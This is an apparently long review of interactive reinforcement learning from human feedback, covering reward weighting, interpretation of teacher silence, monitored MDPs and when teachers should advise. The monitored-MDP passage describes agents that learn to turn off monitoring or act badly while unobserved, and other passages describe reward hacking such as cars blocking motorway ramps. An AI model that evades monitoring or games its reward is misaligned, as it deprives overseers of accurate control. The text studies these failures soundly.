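In the choice between a and b, suppose that b takes two steps longer because it leaves more room around a pedestrian, and that the designer forgot to include pedestrians in the reward. The Q-values are still −40 and −42, and the human model's predictions are still −0.5 and +1, so by the same arithmetic the car stops giving the pedestrian room on attempt 56. The learner cannot tell this case from the one in which the teacher was mistaken. In the simultaneous version, the teacher could train again, but would have to keep doing so for as long as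 the car drives, because each correction decays.

Potential-based shaping would make the error in the environmental reward even harder to correct. It guarantees that the best policy is the one that reward defines, which helps only if the reward is right.

A severe penalty for crashing might teach a car that is still learning never to leave its parking space. Knox and colleagues argue that any leniency to prevent this belongs in a temporary shaping reward. The designer sets the true penalty at a level that people would accept on the road, starts training with a smaller one, and raises it as the car improves. As in TAMER+RL, the designer gradually withdraws the aid, which leaves the car with an objective that someone has checked.

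The task's own reward can also be flawed, because it often includes advice that its designer gave in advance. Thirteen of the 19 papers rewarded ways of driving as well as outcomes, for example by penalizing lane changes or rewarding the car for keeping to the middle of the lane. A penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who behaves unpredictably. Of the ten papers that the reviewers studied most closely, eight rewarded ways of driving, and none of these eight distinguished the goal from the advice in its reward. A learner that gives such a reward priority over the teacher's is following the designer's advice over that of someone who is watching it act.

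Deferring to the environmental reward is therefore sensible when it measures the outcomes people want, with the right weights, as in Mountain Car or a board game, but risky when it omits something the teacher can see. Knox and colleagues' test can distinguish these cases by comparing two drives. If people agree that one drive is better but it has the lower return, the reward is wrong, and more practice will only make the learner better at maximizing the wrong reward.

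### Learning how much weight each source deserves

A fixed schedule settles in advance how much the teacher counts. Sridharan (2011), in *Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Interaction with Non-expert Humans in Agent Domains*, made the weight depend on evidence instead. His learner keeps a list of the best policies it has found from the environmental reward, and checks how often each one would choose the same action as a policy based on the human feedback. The human weight is the average agreement, in which better policies count for more:

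w = Σ (performance × agreement) / Σ performance.

If one Tetris policy clears 100 lines and agrees with the teacher 80% of the time, and another clears 50 lines and agrees 50% of the time, the weight is (80 + 25) / 150 = 0.7. Four non-experts gave feedback in the tests, about twice per game in Tetris. The learner cleared significantly more lines with the learned weight than with one that faded after each game. The learned weight also helped in a simulated soccer task, where about one in ten human inputs was deliberately wrong.

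This protects the learner from a careless teacher, but it measures the teacher by the environmental reward. A teacher who objects to a flaw in that reward will disagree with the policies that exploit it and so lose influence. The teacher also gains influence by agreeing with what the learner already does, even though advice is least useful then.

More recent work has not found a weight for human reward that suits every case. Two studies trained robots partly on brain signals, so the person did not have to press anything. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), a weight of 0.3 worked best. At 0.4 and above, the robot improved early but then levelled off or got worse, and became overcautious. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), the highest of three weights, 0.7, worked best. The two scales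 may not be comparable, and how reliably each system decoded the signals probably matters as much as the weight. The second study also suggests starting with a low human weight, to leave room for exploration, and raising it later. TAMER+RL does the reverse, but raising the weight makes sense if the human signal reflects preferences that the task's reward lacks.

Other methods keep the designer's reward and learn a correction to it. They use preference comparisons instead of reward during the task, but they also have to combine two sources. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) treats the true reward as the sum of a first guess, available before training, and a correction that a neural network learns from the comparisons. The guess can come from an engineer, a language model or demonstrations. On a task where a robot arm has to press a button, the usual method of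 retraining a reward learned from demonstrations stalled at 20% success, while adding a learned correction to the same reward reached 100%.

The correction at each step is limited to between −1 and 1, and Cao and colleagues rescale the designer's first guess at the reward to a similar size. People can therefore overrule an ordinary difference in the designer's reward between two actions, but not an extreme one at a single step. The method coped even when the researchers reversed the meaning of the first guess. In the main experiments, the comparisons came from a program that used the true reward, so they were better than most people's would be.

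*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses human preferences to correct rewards that lead to seriously bad behaviour. In one example, a traffic system is rewarded for a high average speed, which the cars can achieve by blocking the ramps onto the motorway. The method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, trains a policy on the designer's reward and has people judge whether it or a safer reference policy behaves better. Where people agree with the designer's reward, a penalty keeps the correction near zero. Where they disagree, the correction can raise the reward for the behaviour they preferred or lower it for the other. The method favours lowering it, because most known cases of reward hacking come from setting the reward for some behaviour too high.

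Both penalties weaken during training, so the correction can depart further from the designer's reward in case that reward is wrong in some other way. In TAMER+RL, by contrast, the teacher loses influence over time. On a set of tasks built to expose flaws in the designer's reward, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. It also did substantially better than a correction without the penalties and the reference policy, which is essentially Cao and colleagues' approach. The comparisons were again simulated, and the method needs a reference policy that is safe enough to make the flaws stand out.

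With several teachers, a learner can compare them with one another. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn one reward model from all the teachers' comparisons, together with a trust value α for each teacher. The probability that a teacher prefers one recording to another is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α · D))

where D is how much more reward the model gives the preferred recording. For D = 1, a teacher with α = 2 makes that choice 88% of the time, one with α = 0 chooses at random, and one with α = −2 makes it only 12% of the time. The learner can still use the last teacher's answers by reversing them.

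But if every trust value and the whole reward model change sign, all these probabilities stay the same. The comparisons are therefore equally consistent with honest teachers and with saboteurs, and a learner that settles on the wrong explanation will pursue the opposite of the goal. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by assuming that most teachers are reliable. When that was true in their synthetic tests, the method found the correct sign about 99% of the time. The method weighs teachers only against each other, and the same approach would not settle a conflict between one teacher and one environmental reward, because two disagreeing sources have no majority.

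## When the teacher is silent or has left

Methods for combining human reward with the task's reward weigh the signals a teacher sends. At many steps the teacher sends nothing, and the learner has to interpret the silence. The teacher may approve but see no need to say so, may be withholding praise out of disapproval, may have no opinion, or may have left the room.

Suppose a household robot predicts its owner's reward for each action, and each update halves the error in the prediction. It predicts 0.4 for putting a wet glass straight on the shelf and −0.2 for drying the glass first, because the owner once punished it for being slow. The robot puts a wet glass on the shelf, the owner gives no feedback, and the robot records a reward of 0. Its prediction for the shelf drops to 0.2.

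If the owner was content, the robot has lowered its prediction for a correct action. If the owner only ever praises and was withholding praise, the prediction has moved in the right direction, but more silence can only bring it closer to 0. That is still above the −0.2 predicted for drying, so the robot will keep putting wet glasses on the shelf. If the owner doesn't care where wet glasses go, the robot has recorded a judgement the owner never made. If the owner was out, and would have punished the robot with −1 for shelving a wet glass, the robot is learning to expect no punishment for it.

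A learner that skips the update, as the original TAMER does, avoids these false lessons. But it also misses what it could have learned from the owner's silence in the first two cases.

### Teachers who mainly reward and teachers who mainly punish

In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) argue that a learner can tell whether a teacher's silence means approval or disapproval if it knows the teacher's habits. Silence from a dog trainer who gives treats and never scolds means disapproval, while silence from one who only scolds means the dog got it right.

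In their task, a cartoon dog stands in the middle of a field. Every two seconds a rat appears at one of twelve points around the edge, and the dog runs up, down, left or right. The teacher can reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. An earlier account by Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, adds that teachers were to stop when the dog had learned the task or seemed unable to learn more.

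Two studies with volunteers, many of them dog trainers, produced 227 training sessions. In 125 of these, the teacher responded to most right moves but ignored most wrong ones. In 93, the teacher responded to most moves of both kinds. In six, the teacher responded mainly to mistakes, and in three the teacher hardly responded at all. Paid online workers more often responded to most moves of both kinds. Of their 519 sessions, with a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow as the learner, 446 were balanced, 59 relied mainly on reward and four mainly on punishment. The workers earned a bonus if the agent learned well, which may have encouraged them to respond to everything. In both groups, very few people clearly used silence to mean approval.

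Loftin and colleagues' model assumes that the teacher first judges whether the action was right, and misjudges it with probability ε. The teacher then stays silent with probability μ₊ after an action that seemed right, and μ₋ after one that seemed wrong. This gives

P(silence if the action was right) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence if the action was wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋.

Their algorithm SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) uses these probabilities to update its belief about which action the teacher wants. Say a rat appears at a new point, so each of the four directions has a 25% chance of being right. The dog runs up and the teacher does nothing. For a teacher who mainly rewards, take μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. The probability of silence is then 0.14 if up was right and 0.86 if it was wrong, and the chance that up is right falls to

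0.25 × 0.14 / (0.25 × 0.14 + 0.75 × 0.86) = 0.05.

For a teacher who mainly punishes, μ₊ and μ₋ swap values, and the same silence raises the chance to 67%. Explicit praise from either teacher would raise it to 86%, and two silences from the punishing teacher after the same move would raise it to 93%. If a teacher is equally likely to stay silent after right and wrong moves, silence leaves the chance at 25%, which is how Advise treats every silence.

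A learner seldom knows these habits in advance, so a version called I-SABL infers them. Explicit rewards and punishments first give it a provisional idea of the right direction for some of the rats. It then checks how often the teacher stayed silent after right and wrong moves there, and weighs every combination of μ₊ and μ₋ by how well it fits. With those weights it chooses again, for each rat, the direction with the highest score:

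α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences.

It repeats the cycle until its choices stop changing. The weight β is positive for a teacher who mainly punishes and negative for one who mainly rewards. With the numbers above, one silence would count as about 0.62 of a reward if the learner were certain of the punisher's habits.

### Did reading silence help?

The first volunteer study compared SABL with two learners that average the numbers they receive. One ignored silence and the other recorded it as 0, as Cobot did. Of the 126 participants, 71 finished training at least one agent. SABL learned the right response to all twelve rats in 53% of its sessions, compared with 17% for the learner that ignored silence and 19% for the one that recorded it as 0.

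This result is weaker evidence for interpreting silence than it seems, because the version of SABL in that study assumed that teachers were equally silent after right and wrong moves. It therefore learned nothing from silence either, and its advantage must have come from how it handled explicit signals. Recording silence as zero did no visible harm, perhaps because teachers ended the session soon after the dog had learned, before correct moves could receive many zeros.

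The second study, which is the better test, compared I-SABL with the same version of SABL. Nearly all of its participants had some experience of training dogs, and 26 of the 43 finished training at least one agent. I-SABL learned all twelve responses in 50% of its sessions and SABL in 23% (p < 0.01). I-SABL did better only late in training, as expected if it first has to learn the teacher's habits. In about three quarters of these sessions the teacher mainly rewarded at the start, so I-SABL's advantage came mostly from treating silence as disapproval.

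Experiments with simulated teachers tested how a learner performs when it makes wrong assumptions about the teacher's habits. The teacher taught a route on a grid of 225 squares, and the learner had to identify the target policy from 192 possibilities. The table gives the average number of steps this took.

| Simulated teacher | Learner infers habits | Learner ignores silence | Learner knows habits | Learner assumes the opposite habits |
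|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly rewards | 69 | 153 | 65 | usually failed |
| Mainly punishes | 76 | 191 | 51 | usually failed |

Inferring the teacher's habits did not slow learning when the teacher responded to nearly everything (44 steps, against 47 when silence was ignored). The teacher who mainly punished had to send I-SABL only 15 signals on average, because the learner took each unpunished step as a sign that it was acting correctly. However, these teachers followed the model exactly, which real teachers do not do.

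I-SABL does not account for a teacher's absence. If a teacher who mainly punishes leaves, it counts every mistake made while they are gone as approved. It also assumes that a teacher's strategy stays fixed. In the first study, teachers kept the same strategy through both halves of about 85% of sessions, but one participant described rewarding every correct move at first and then only some of them at random, while ignoring mistakes throughout. Loftin and colleagues point out that silence in such a session gradually changes from a sign of disapproval to something neutral or even positive.

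### Pac-Man's silent teachers

Cederborg and colleagues tested three fixed interpretations of silence, using Pac-Man judgements from 26 volunteers. The learner, which used Advise, ignored the moves that received no feedback, counted them as "right", or counted them as "wrong". Counting them as "right" worked best on both boards.

The experimenters also tried to change what people meant by silence. After the volunteers had judged two videos without any hint about silence, the experimenters told half of them that Pac-Man would take it to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that Pac-Man would take it to mean it could have done better. Everyone then judged the same two videos again, mirrored so that they looked new.

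Compared with the original judgements, those from the first group lowered scores from 462 to 447 on one board and from 413 to 371 on the other. With the second group's judgements, scores barely changed (459 and 410). Both groups were judging for a second time, so tiredness does not explain why only the first group's judgements got worse. Even when people had been told that silence would count as criticism, the learner did better when it counted silence as approval.

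Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that treating silence as approval worked best partly because the experimenters had played the recorded games themselves, and played better than chance. The learner did better when they labelled every move in the videos "right" than when they labelled every move "wrong". If 80% of the moves in a video are good, and people are silent equally often after good and bad moves, then 80% of the silent moves are good, even though silence gives no information about any move. In a beginner's games, most of the moves this rule approved would be mistakes. The quality of the recorded play would also explain why reading silence as approval worked best here, even though hardly anyone in Loftin and colleagues' studies gave feedback only for mistakes.

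### When nobody is watching

Knowing the teacher's habits does not help the learner interpret silence if the teacher did not see the action. The learner then has to represent a reward that exists but that it cannot see. To do this, *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) adds a monitor to the usual Markov decision process. The monitor, which might be a sensor or an owner who comes and goes, has its own states, actions and rewards, and it determines whether the agent sees the reward for its last action. At each step the agent receives either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means that the reward was not observed. The agent's goal is to maximize all the rewards, seen and unseen, including any penalty for being monitored, so a robot that spills water does equally badly whether or not its owner is there.

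Recording an unobserved reward (⊥) as 0 gives the agent a reason to avoid being monitored. For example, suppose an agent moves between three places, A, B and C, and can turn monitoring on or off without penalty. Moving from B to A gives a reward of −10, and returning gives +2. Between B and C, the reward is +1 in one direction and −1 in the other. If the agent turns monitoring off for the moves with negative rewards, it records +2 for each round trip to A and +1 for each round trip to C. It therefore chooses A, although the true total reward for that trip is −8.

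Parisi and colleagues found the same failure on a grid of nine squares. The goal gave a reward of 1, some squares gave a penalty of 10, and each step under observation gave a penalty of 0.2. They ran five variants of Q-learning 100 times each. The agent that recorded missing rewards as 0 always learned to walk across the penalty squares unobserved. The agent that skipped the update whenever a reward was missing asked for observation at every step and received the 0.2 penalty each time. In the version where a button switched the monitor on and off, this agent moved at random whenever the monitor was off. Only one variant learned the best policy in all three versions of the task. It kept an average of the rewards it had seen for each action in each state, and used that average whenever the reward was missing.

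While unobserved, such an agent can still learn where its actions lead and how to get observed, and it can use remembered rewards to improve its policy. It cannot learn the worth of an action that nobody has ever watched. Parisi and colleagues prove that the agent will eventually learn the best policy if it can keep returning to every state, if every reward is visible at least some of the time, and if the monitor reports either the true reward or nothing. Human teachers fail to meet the last condition whenever their standards shift.

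The agent also has to know when a reward is missing, and people don't send a signal such as ⊥ to mark this. A robot could use a camera to detect whether its owner is in the room, but it would have more trouble detecting whether a silent owner is content or reading messages.

### Getting observed, and what to assume otherwise

Observing a reward may bring a penalty, so the agent has to decide when observing is worthwhile. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes an agent that must press a button, and then take a penalty at every step, to see what a large coin and a small coin are worth. Reinforcement learners often explore by assuming that anything they have not seen is highly rewarding. In this example, that assumption makes both coins look equally valuable, so the agent takes the small one, which is nearer, to end the penalties sooner.

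Some rewards may never be visible, for example if the owner is never home in the evening. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, have the agent assume the worst about these. If one path leads to gold bars and another to either a snake or a treasure chest, and the agent can never see which, it takes the gold. But an agent that assumes the worst too early will never look at rewards it could have seen. The algorithm therefore sets aside some attempts purely for observing. After n failed tries at seeing a reward, the highest chance of success it still considers plausible is

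1 − e^(−c/n)

where c sets how cautious it is about giving up. With c = 3, that is 95% after one try, about 10% after 30 and 1% after 300, so the agent gradually loses interest.

On 48 test problems, this algorithm did better than the previous best on 43 and about as well on the other five. When a monitor revealed rewards only 5% of the time, an agent given the monitor's rules in advance needed 30% fewer steps, so telling a robot when its owner will be home could be worthwhile. However, because the agent assumes the worst, it will also avoid useful actions that nobody happened to watch.

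A neural network can instead estimate an unseen reward from similar situations. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) tested this in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* with a simulated robot that earned 1 for watering a dry plant and lost 1 for watering a wet one. With a learned model of the reward, the robot behaved almost optimally even in some tasks where part of the reward was never visible. But the model also extended rewards to cases where they did not apply, so a robot praised for watering ferns, for example, might overwater a cactus.

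One remedy is to train several reward models and optimize for the most pessimistic predictions. If eight of ten models predict +1 for watering an unfamiliar plant and two predict −1, the average of all ten is 0.6, but the average of the worst two is −1, so the robot leaves the plant alone. This works only if the models disagree, because if all ten wrongly predict +1, the robot will water the plant.

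### A model in the teacher's place

When a teacher leaves for good, often long before the learner has finished training, the learner gets no more feedback. GUIDE, a 2024 method for learning from continuous ratings, replaces the absent teacher with a model. While the teacher is present, the learner adds their ratings, from −1 to 1, to the game's sparse reward, which comes at the end of an attempt. Meanwhile, a network learns to predict each rating from three consecutive images and the learner's actions. After the teacher leaves, the network's predictions replace the ratings, so the learner never has to interpret the teacher's silence.

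The network also learns any inconsistencies in the ratings. Ji and Chen designed Pref-GUIDE to give it better training data. Each five seconds of play contains ten ratings, which give Pref-GUIDE 45 pairs of short clips to compare. It treats ratings that differ by less than 5% of the scale as ties. The network then learns rewards that agree with these comparisons. Because both clips in a pair come from the same five seconds, no pair compares clumsy play from the first minute with good play from the ninth, and the network has to learn that difference indirectly.

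A second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, trains one such network for each of the 50 people in the GUIDE recordings. All 50 networks then vote on every pair of clips, and the share of votes becomes the label for training a final reward model. A pair that splits the vote evenly therefore has little effect.

Ji and Chen tested both versions by restarting training from copies of the agents saved when the original teachers stopped. The agents then trained without people for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the other two games, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek.

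With the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, the individual version of Pref-GUIDE beat GUIDE in all three games. With all 50, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt, so converting ratings to preferences does not make up for poor ratings. Voting did best with both groups, and in the two longer games it beat a reward that experts had built from distances and the area explored. The 15 top scorers made up 30% of the teachers and contributed 30 to 31% of the winning votes, so their networks' votes matched the majority hardly more often than those of the other teachers' networks. Voting therefore seems to work by cancelling out individual errors rather than by giving the better teachers more influence.

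It cannot cancel errors that most teachers share, and nobody is left to notice them. A teacher who sees an agent develop a bad habit can start punishing it, but a model that wrongly rewards the habit will keep doing so for the remaining 50 minutes, while the agent gets better at collecting that reward. The agent may also improve enough to reach situations that no teacher ever rated, where the model's output is only a guess, as with the cactus. TAMER+RL limits the damage by reducing the model's influence over time, but if the model keeps its full weight, only the game's sparse reward can counteract its errors. A few more minutes of ratings on the agent's new behaviour could expose such errors, but Pref-GUIDE is designed to need no further human input.

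## Deciding when the teacher should give feedback

A reward model can rate every step an agent takes, but a person has to choose which steps are worth a signal. We can state that choice as a comparison. A signal is worth giving when

p × gain > (1 − p) × loss + effort

where p is the probability that the signal is right. The gain is what a right signal adds to what the learner would have learned in silence, the loss is the damage a wrong signal does, and the effort is what the signal demands of the teacher.

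In an invented example, the teacher is right 80% of the time, a wrong signal does damage of 5, and the effort of giving feedback is 1, so the right-hand side is 0.2 × 5 + 1 = 2. If a right signal would gain 5, the left-hand side is 0.8 × 5 = 4 and the teacher should speak. If it would gain only 1, the left-hand side is 0.8 and the teacher should stay passive, despite usually being right. The break-even gain is 2.5, compared with about 1.3 for a teacher who is right 95% of the time and 7 for one who guesses and is right half the time.

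Neither the teacher, the learner nor the designer has access to all four quantities. The teacher knows the effort but cannot see what the learner would have done without the feedback, and the gain depends on that. The learner has its own value estimates but no information about whether the teacher is busy or mistaken. The designer can measure averages over many sessions, but not the value of one signal at one moment. Most systems do not try to estimate the quantities that depend on the human. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works and found that only ten modelled uncertainty about the person.

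Even the teacher's accuracy is hard to judge, because skill at the task is a poor guide to how accurate the teacher's feedback will be. Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, used trained programs to teach others to clean a table in simulation. The program that earned the most reward nearly always took the shorter of two routes and had never visited some situations on the other. A program that earned less but had explored both routes evenly taught better, presumably because beginners reach situations that the top-earning program had never visited.

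How much wrong advice harms learning depends on how the learner uses it. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, tested Knox and Stone's four successful ways of combining human and environmental reward on cart pole, with a simulated teacher that advised at every step. When the advice was right only half the time, all four did badly, and control sharing never settled on a policy. When errors were common, action biasing and control sharing did far worse than reward shaping and Q augmentation. This reverses Knox and Stone's ranking, because bad advice does the most harm when it steers the learner directly.

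In an easy task, an agent may gain almost nothing from a teacher's input. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simple environment without threats, in which the researchers told the agent in advance to go up whenever it was on a ladder. The rule looked harmless, but the agent learned significantly worse with it.

### Fixed schedules

The simplest approach is to fix the timing before training starts. Yu and colleagues compared three schedules, with advice given mainly early in training, mainly late, or at regular intervals throughout. They used a small version of Pac-Man with two pieces of food and one ghost on a board of 25 squares. Ten volunteers each trained agents in five sessions of 30,000 games, most of which ran too fast for a person to follow. Volunteers could slow the game down to give advice, and by default advised on about 1% of the steps.

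Yu and colleagues found that early advice was clearly the best and conclude that people should step in as soon as possible, but their design favoured early advice. The weight on human advice fell in equal steps from 1 to 0 over the 30,000 games, so advice in the last tenth of training counted for less than a tenth as much as advice at the start. Early advice also has more games left in which to help. Knox and Stone allowed for this second advantage, and their agents usually did better if they had first learned alone.

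Researchers still use fixed feedback rates, mainly because a fixed rate makes algorithms easy to compare. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026) uses a simulated adviser that gives advice at a frequency of 0.5 and is right either always or 90% of the time. Such an adviser advises as often on actions the learner has mastered as on actions it has never tried. This is harmless in a simulation, where advice takes no effort, but a person would spend most of a long session confirming what the learner already knew.

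### A teacher with a limited budget

A teacher who can give advice only a limited number of times has to look for the moments when it will help most. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied this with a program that had mastered the task and taught another program by telling it which action to take next. The student learned from the environmental reward as usual and treated the advised action as lucky exploration.

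Their baseline, early advising, spends the whole budget on the first states that the student reaches. Importance advising saves it for states where the choice of action matters. The importance of a state is

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where the maximum and minimum are over the available actions and the Q-values are the teacher's. Suppose Pac-Man reaches a junction where the teacher values the three possible moves at 900, 870 and 600, because a ghost is approaching from the third direction. The importance is 300. In a quiet corridor the two possible moves might be worth 880 and 875, so the importance is 5. With a threshold of 200, the teacher speaks at the junction and stays silent in the corridor.

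Importance is the most that correct advice could gain, by the teacher's estimates. The actual gain is the difference in value between the best move and the one the student was about to make, which is zero if the student had already chosen the best move. In mistake correcting, the student therefore announces its move first, and the teacher gives advice only if the state is important and the student's move differs from the teacher's choice. This can still waste advice. At the junction, the teacher would correct a student that had chosen the 870 move, for a gain of only 30.

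In Pac-Man, the students practised for 1,000 games and the teachers could advise 1,000 times, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. Mistake correcting consistently beat importance advising, which was usually slightly better than early advising. Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each pair of teacher and student and reported the best, which favours the first two methods because early advising has no threshold to tune. The differences were smaller in Mountain Car, where the teachers could advise 100 times.

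The best timing depended on the student. Students with a crude description of the game learned a simple policy, and they did best when they received most of the advice in their first ten games. Early advising by a similar teacher did not significantly help students with a better description. For them, mistake correcting worked best when the teacher spread the advice over 100 games.

Whether the student could surpass the teacher also mattered. Teachers with the crude description could speed up the more capable students, but did best when they used their budget quickly, before the students overtook them. The accuracy in the comparison can therefore fall during training even if the teacher's skill doesn't change, because the student's own choices may become better than the teacher's advice.

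A teacher usually cannot see which move the student is about to make. Torrey and Taylor tried to solve this with predictive advising, in which the teacher learns to predict the student's moves by watching it play. The student keeps changing as it learns, so what the teacher has learned about it is always a little out of date. In most of the Pac-Man tests, the predictions were right about 80 to 86% of the time, and the method matched or nearly matched mistake correcting. But when a capable teacher watched a student that used the crude description, accuracy fell to 61%, and the method did slightly worse than importance advising. In Mountain Car, where the student has three actions to choose from, accuracy was about 50%, and the method was no better than early advising in three of the four comparisons.

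These results all come from software teachers, which had a Q-value for every action, watched every step and never got tired. A person can see that a ghost is close, but has no Q-values to subtract and so cannot apply a threshold of 200. In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) had the teacher learn how to use its advice budget, but their teachers were also programs.

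### Splitting the decision

A budget limits how often the teacher gives advice, but not how long the teacher has to watch. Torrey and Taylor's teachers had to assess the importance of every state until the budget ran out. In *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016), the student instead decides when to ask for the teacher's attention, and the teacher then decides whether to advise.

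The student asks for advice when its own Q-values differ by more than 50. The teacher then looks at the state, applies its own threshold of 200, and corrects the student if it is about to make a mistake. After giving advice, the teacher keeps watching until the student no longer needs any. The student's estimates are poor, so it often asks for advice it doesn't need, but the teacher can dismiss those requests without using up any advice.

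Amir and colleagues compared this with mistake correcting in Pac-Man, using students that had already practised alone for 100 games. The students' scores were almost the same. The teacher assessed about 64,700 states instead of 72,400, or 11% fewer, but took 140 games instead of 90 to use up the budget. Whether this is an improvement depends on the setting. Amir and colleagues point out that a person in a self-driving car is there for the whole journey, so reducing the moments of attention is worthwhile even if they are spread over a longer time. An expert who comes to a laboratory to train a robot would rather finish early.

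When the student asked at random half the time, it learned less and needed more of the teacher's attention, so even its unreliable estimates of importance were useful. Asking when it was uncertain worked worse than asking at random. The student counted itself as uncertain when its Q-values were close together, which often happens because the choice matters little. In the corridor with moves worth 880 and 875, the student would ask for advice when the teacher had nothing useful to say. Amir and colleagues expect uncertainty to be a better guide in tasks where serious mistakes are rare, such as mapping new territory, where a robot can always turn back. They also used software teachers, although they aimed to reduce the effort required of human teachers.

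### Exploring while someone is watching

A learner can also make better use of a teacher's presence without asking for anything. *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2018) gives the example of a robot that knows one safe way to put away cups and is looking for a faster one. If it experiments while nobody is in the kitchen, it may leave broken glass on the floor.

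Attention-modified policy shaping (AMPS) builds on Advise. While a person is watching, the robot picks actions that the person has not yet seen in that state about half the time, and actions with more approval than disapproval the other half. When it is alone, it picks only from the approved actions. If a state has no approved actions, it falls back on ordinary policy shaping. The robot therefore tends to try new actions when someone can judge them, so it learns more from each signal without requiring the teacher to know anything about the learner.

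In a simulation, the robot had to push a cup to a spot at the edge of a table, with a reward of 100 for success and a penalty of 125 if the cup fell off. A simulated teacher watched 20 of the 100 attempts, in two periods of ten. AMPS earned 44% more reward over the run than policy shaping without the change. The advantage was 26% with a teacher who watched half the time and 6% with one who watched throughout, so the method helps most when the teacher can watch only a little of the time.

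The results of a trial with a real robot arm were much less clear. Fourteen people took part, and the analysis covers ten of them. Each taught a robot running one of the two algorithms. They gave feedback for ten attempts, went behind a curtain for five, came back for four and left again for the last one. AMPS earned slightly more reward over these 20 attempts, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.79). When the researchers continued the training in simulation, the advantage was larger but still not significant (p = 0.085). The experimenters also set the periods of attention in advance and gave the robot this information, so the trial did not test whether a robot can detect when someone is watching.

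### Asking a busy teacher

With AMPS, the person still decides when to watch. *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* (Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2019) gives this decision to the robot. In Active AMPS, the robot calls the teacher when no action in the current state has more approval than disapproval and a minimum number of actions has passed since the last request. One approval is enough to end the requests for that state.

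The researchers compared Active AMPS with a version of AMPS that received the teacher's attention at regular intervals, using a simulated task of sorting cups by colour. Over 100 rounds, Active AMPS asked for attention on an average of 18.7 actions, while the other version received it on 184.7. Active AMPS also earned 11% more reward.

Twelve people then taught a real robot to sort cups while they also had to copy lists of eight-letter words by hand at a separate table. Each person worked under three arrangements, and the robot took twelve actions in each.

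| Who decided when to watch | Actions that received feedback | Words copied |
|---|---|---|
| The participant (AMPS) | 5.8 | 77 |
| The robot, at regular intervals | 4.0 | 120 |
| The robot, when it had no approved action (Active AMPS) | 3.0 | 136 |

Participants copied 77.5% more words and gave 48.5% less feedback with Active AMPS than when they decided for themselves whether to give it. Both differences were significant. But regular interruptions alone account for 43 of the 59 extra words, so most of the time saved came from relieving people of the decision, and a smaller part from choosing the right moments. When deciding for themselves, participants gave feedback on nearly half the robot's actions, even though they had words to copy.

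The extra attention did not noticeably improve the robot. When the researchers continued training in simulation from what each robot had learned, the three arrangements produced almost identical results. Twelve actions are too few for a fair test of learning, so the trial shows only that people can get more done. The robot had also practised for 47 actions beforehand, a number the researchers chose so that Active AMPS would already be asking less often. Participants found no arrangement significantly more annoying than another, though few found the robot annoying at all.

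### Asking when progress stalls

Active AMPS counts past approvals, which is practical only when the learner keeps returning to the same states. SPARQ, the method in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025), tracks the learner's progress instead. It asks for help if performance drops by more than a set amount or has not improved for a set number of steps. It also limits the total number of requests and waits for a period after each one before asking again.

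SPARQ was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube, with a program as the teacher. Without help, the arm succeeded 61% of the time. With SPARQ it always succeeded and used 13.2% of the budget, while an arm that asked at every step also always succeeded but used 26.6%. However, an arm that asked at random did just as well with 12.6%. The paper's explanation is that the task is so simple that help is useful at almost any moment. So the experiment shows that asking less often is enough here, but gives no evidence that stalled progress is a good reason to ask. SPARQ also measures progress by the task's own reward or the distance to the goal, so a learner that steadily gets better at exploiting a badly designed reward would have no reason to ask.

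A robot can also get stuck where a person would be no help. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a system to ask when the robot is unlikely to make progress alone and a person is likely to help. The system learns from records of earlier missions, including how much new ground the robot covered after each intervention. To estimate the benefit of human help, they replayed 40 situations in a simulator, once with help and once without. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help.

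Twenty people then supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored outdoors. They also had to check its labels for objects it had detected, so they could not watch it all the time. Each person did three ten-minute sessions: one with no requests for help, one with requests triggered by fixed rules, and one with requests from the learned system. One rule requested help if the robot had moved less than four centimetres in 12 seconds.

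The robot asked for help 10.7 times per session with the learned system and 17.0 times with the fixed rules. It explored 678 square metres with the learned system, 596 with the rules and 569 without requests. Participants rated their workload lowest with the learned system, and their trust in the robot did not differ significantly. This is better evidence than the earlier studies provide, because real people were busy with something else and the task went better. But the robot did not learn from the help during the mission. Jiang and colleagues show that a robot can choose good moments to ask for directions, although these may not be the moments when feedback would teach it most.

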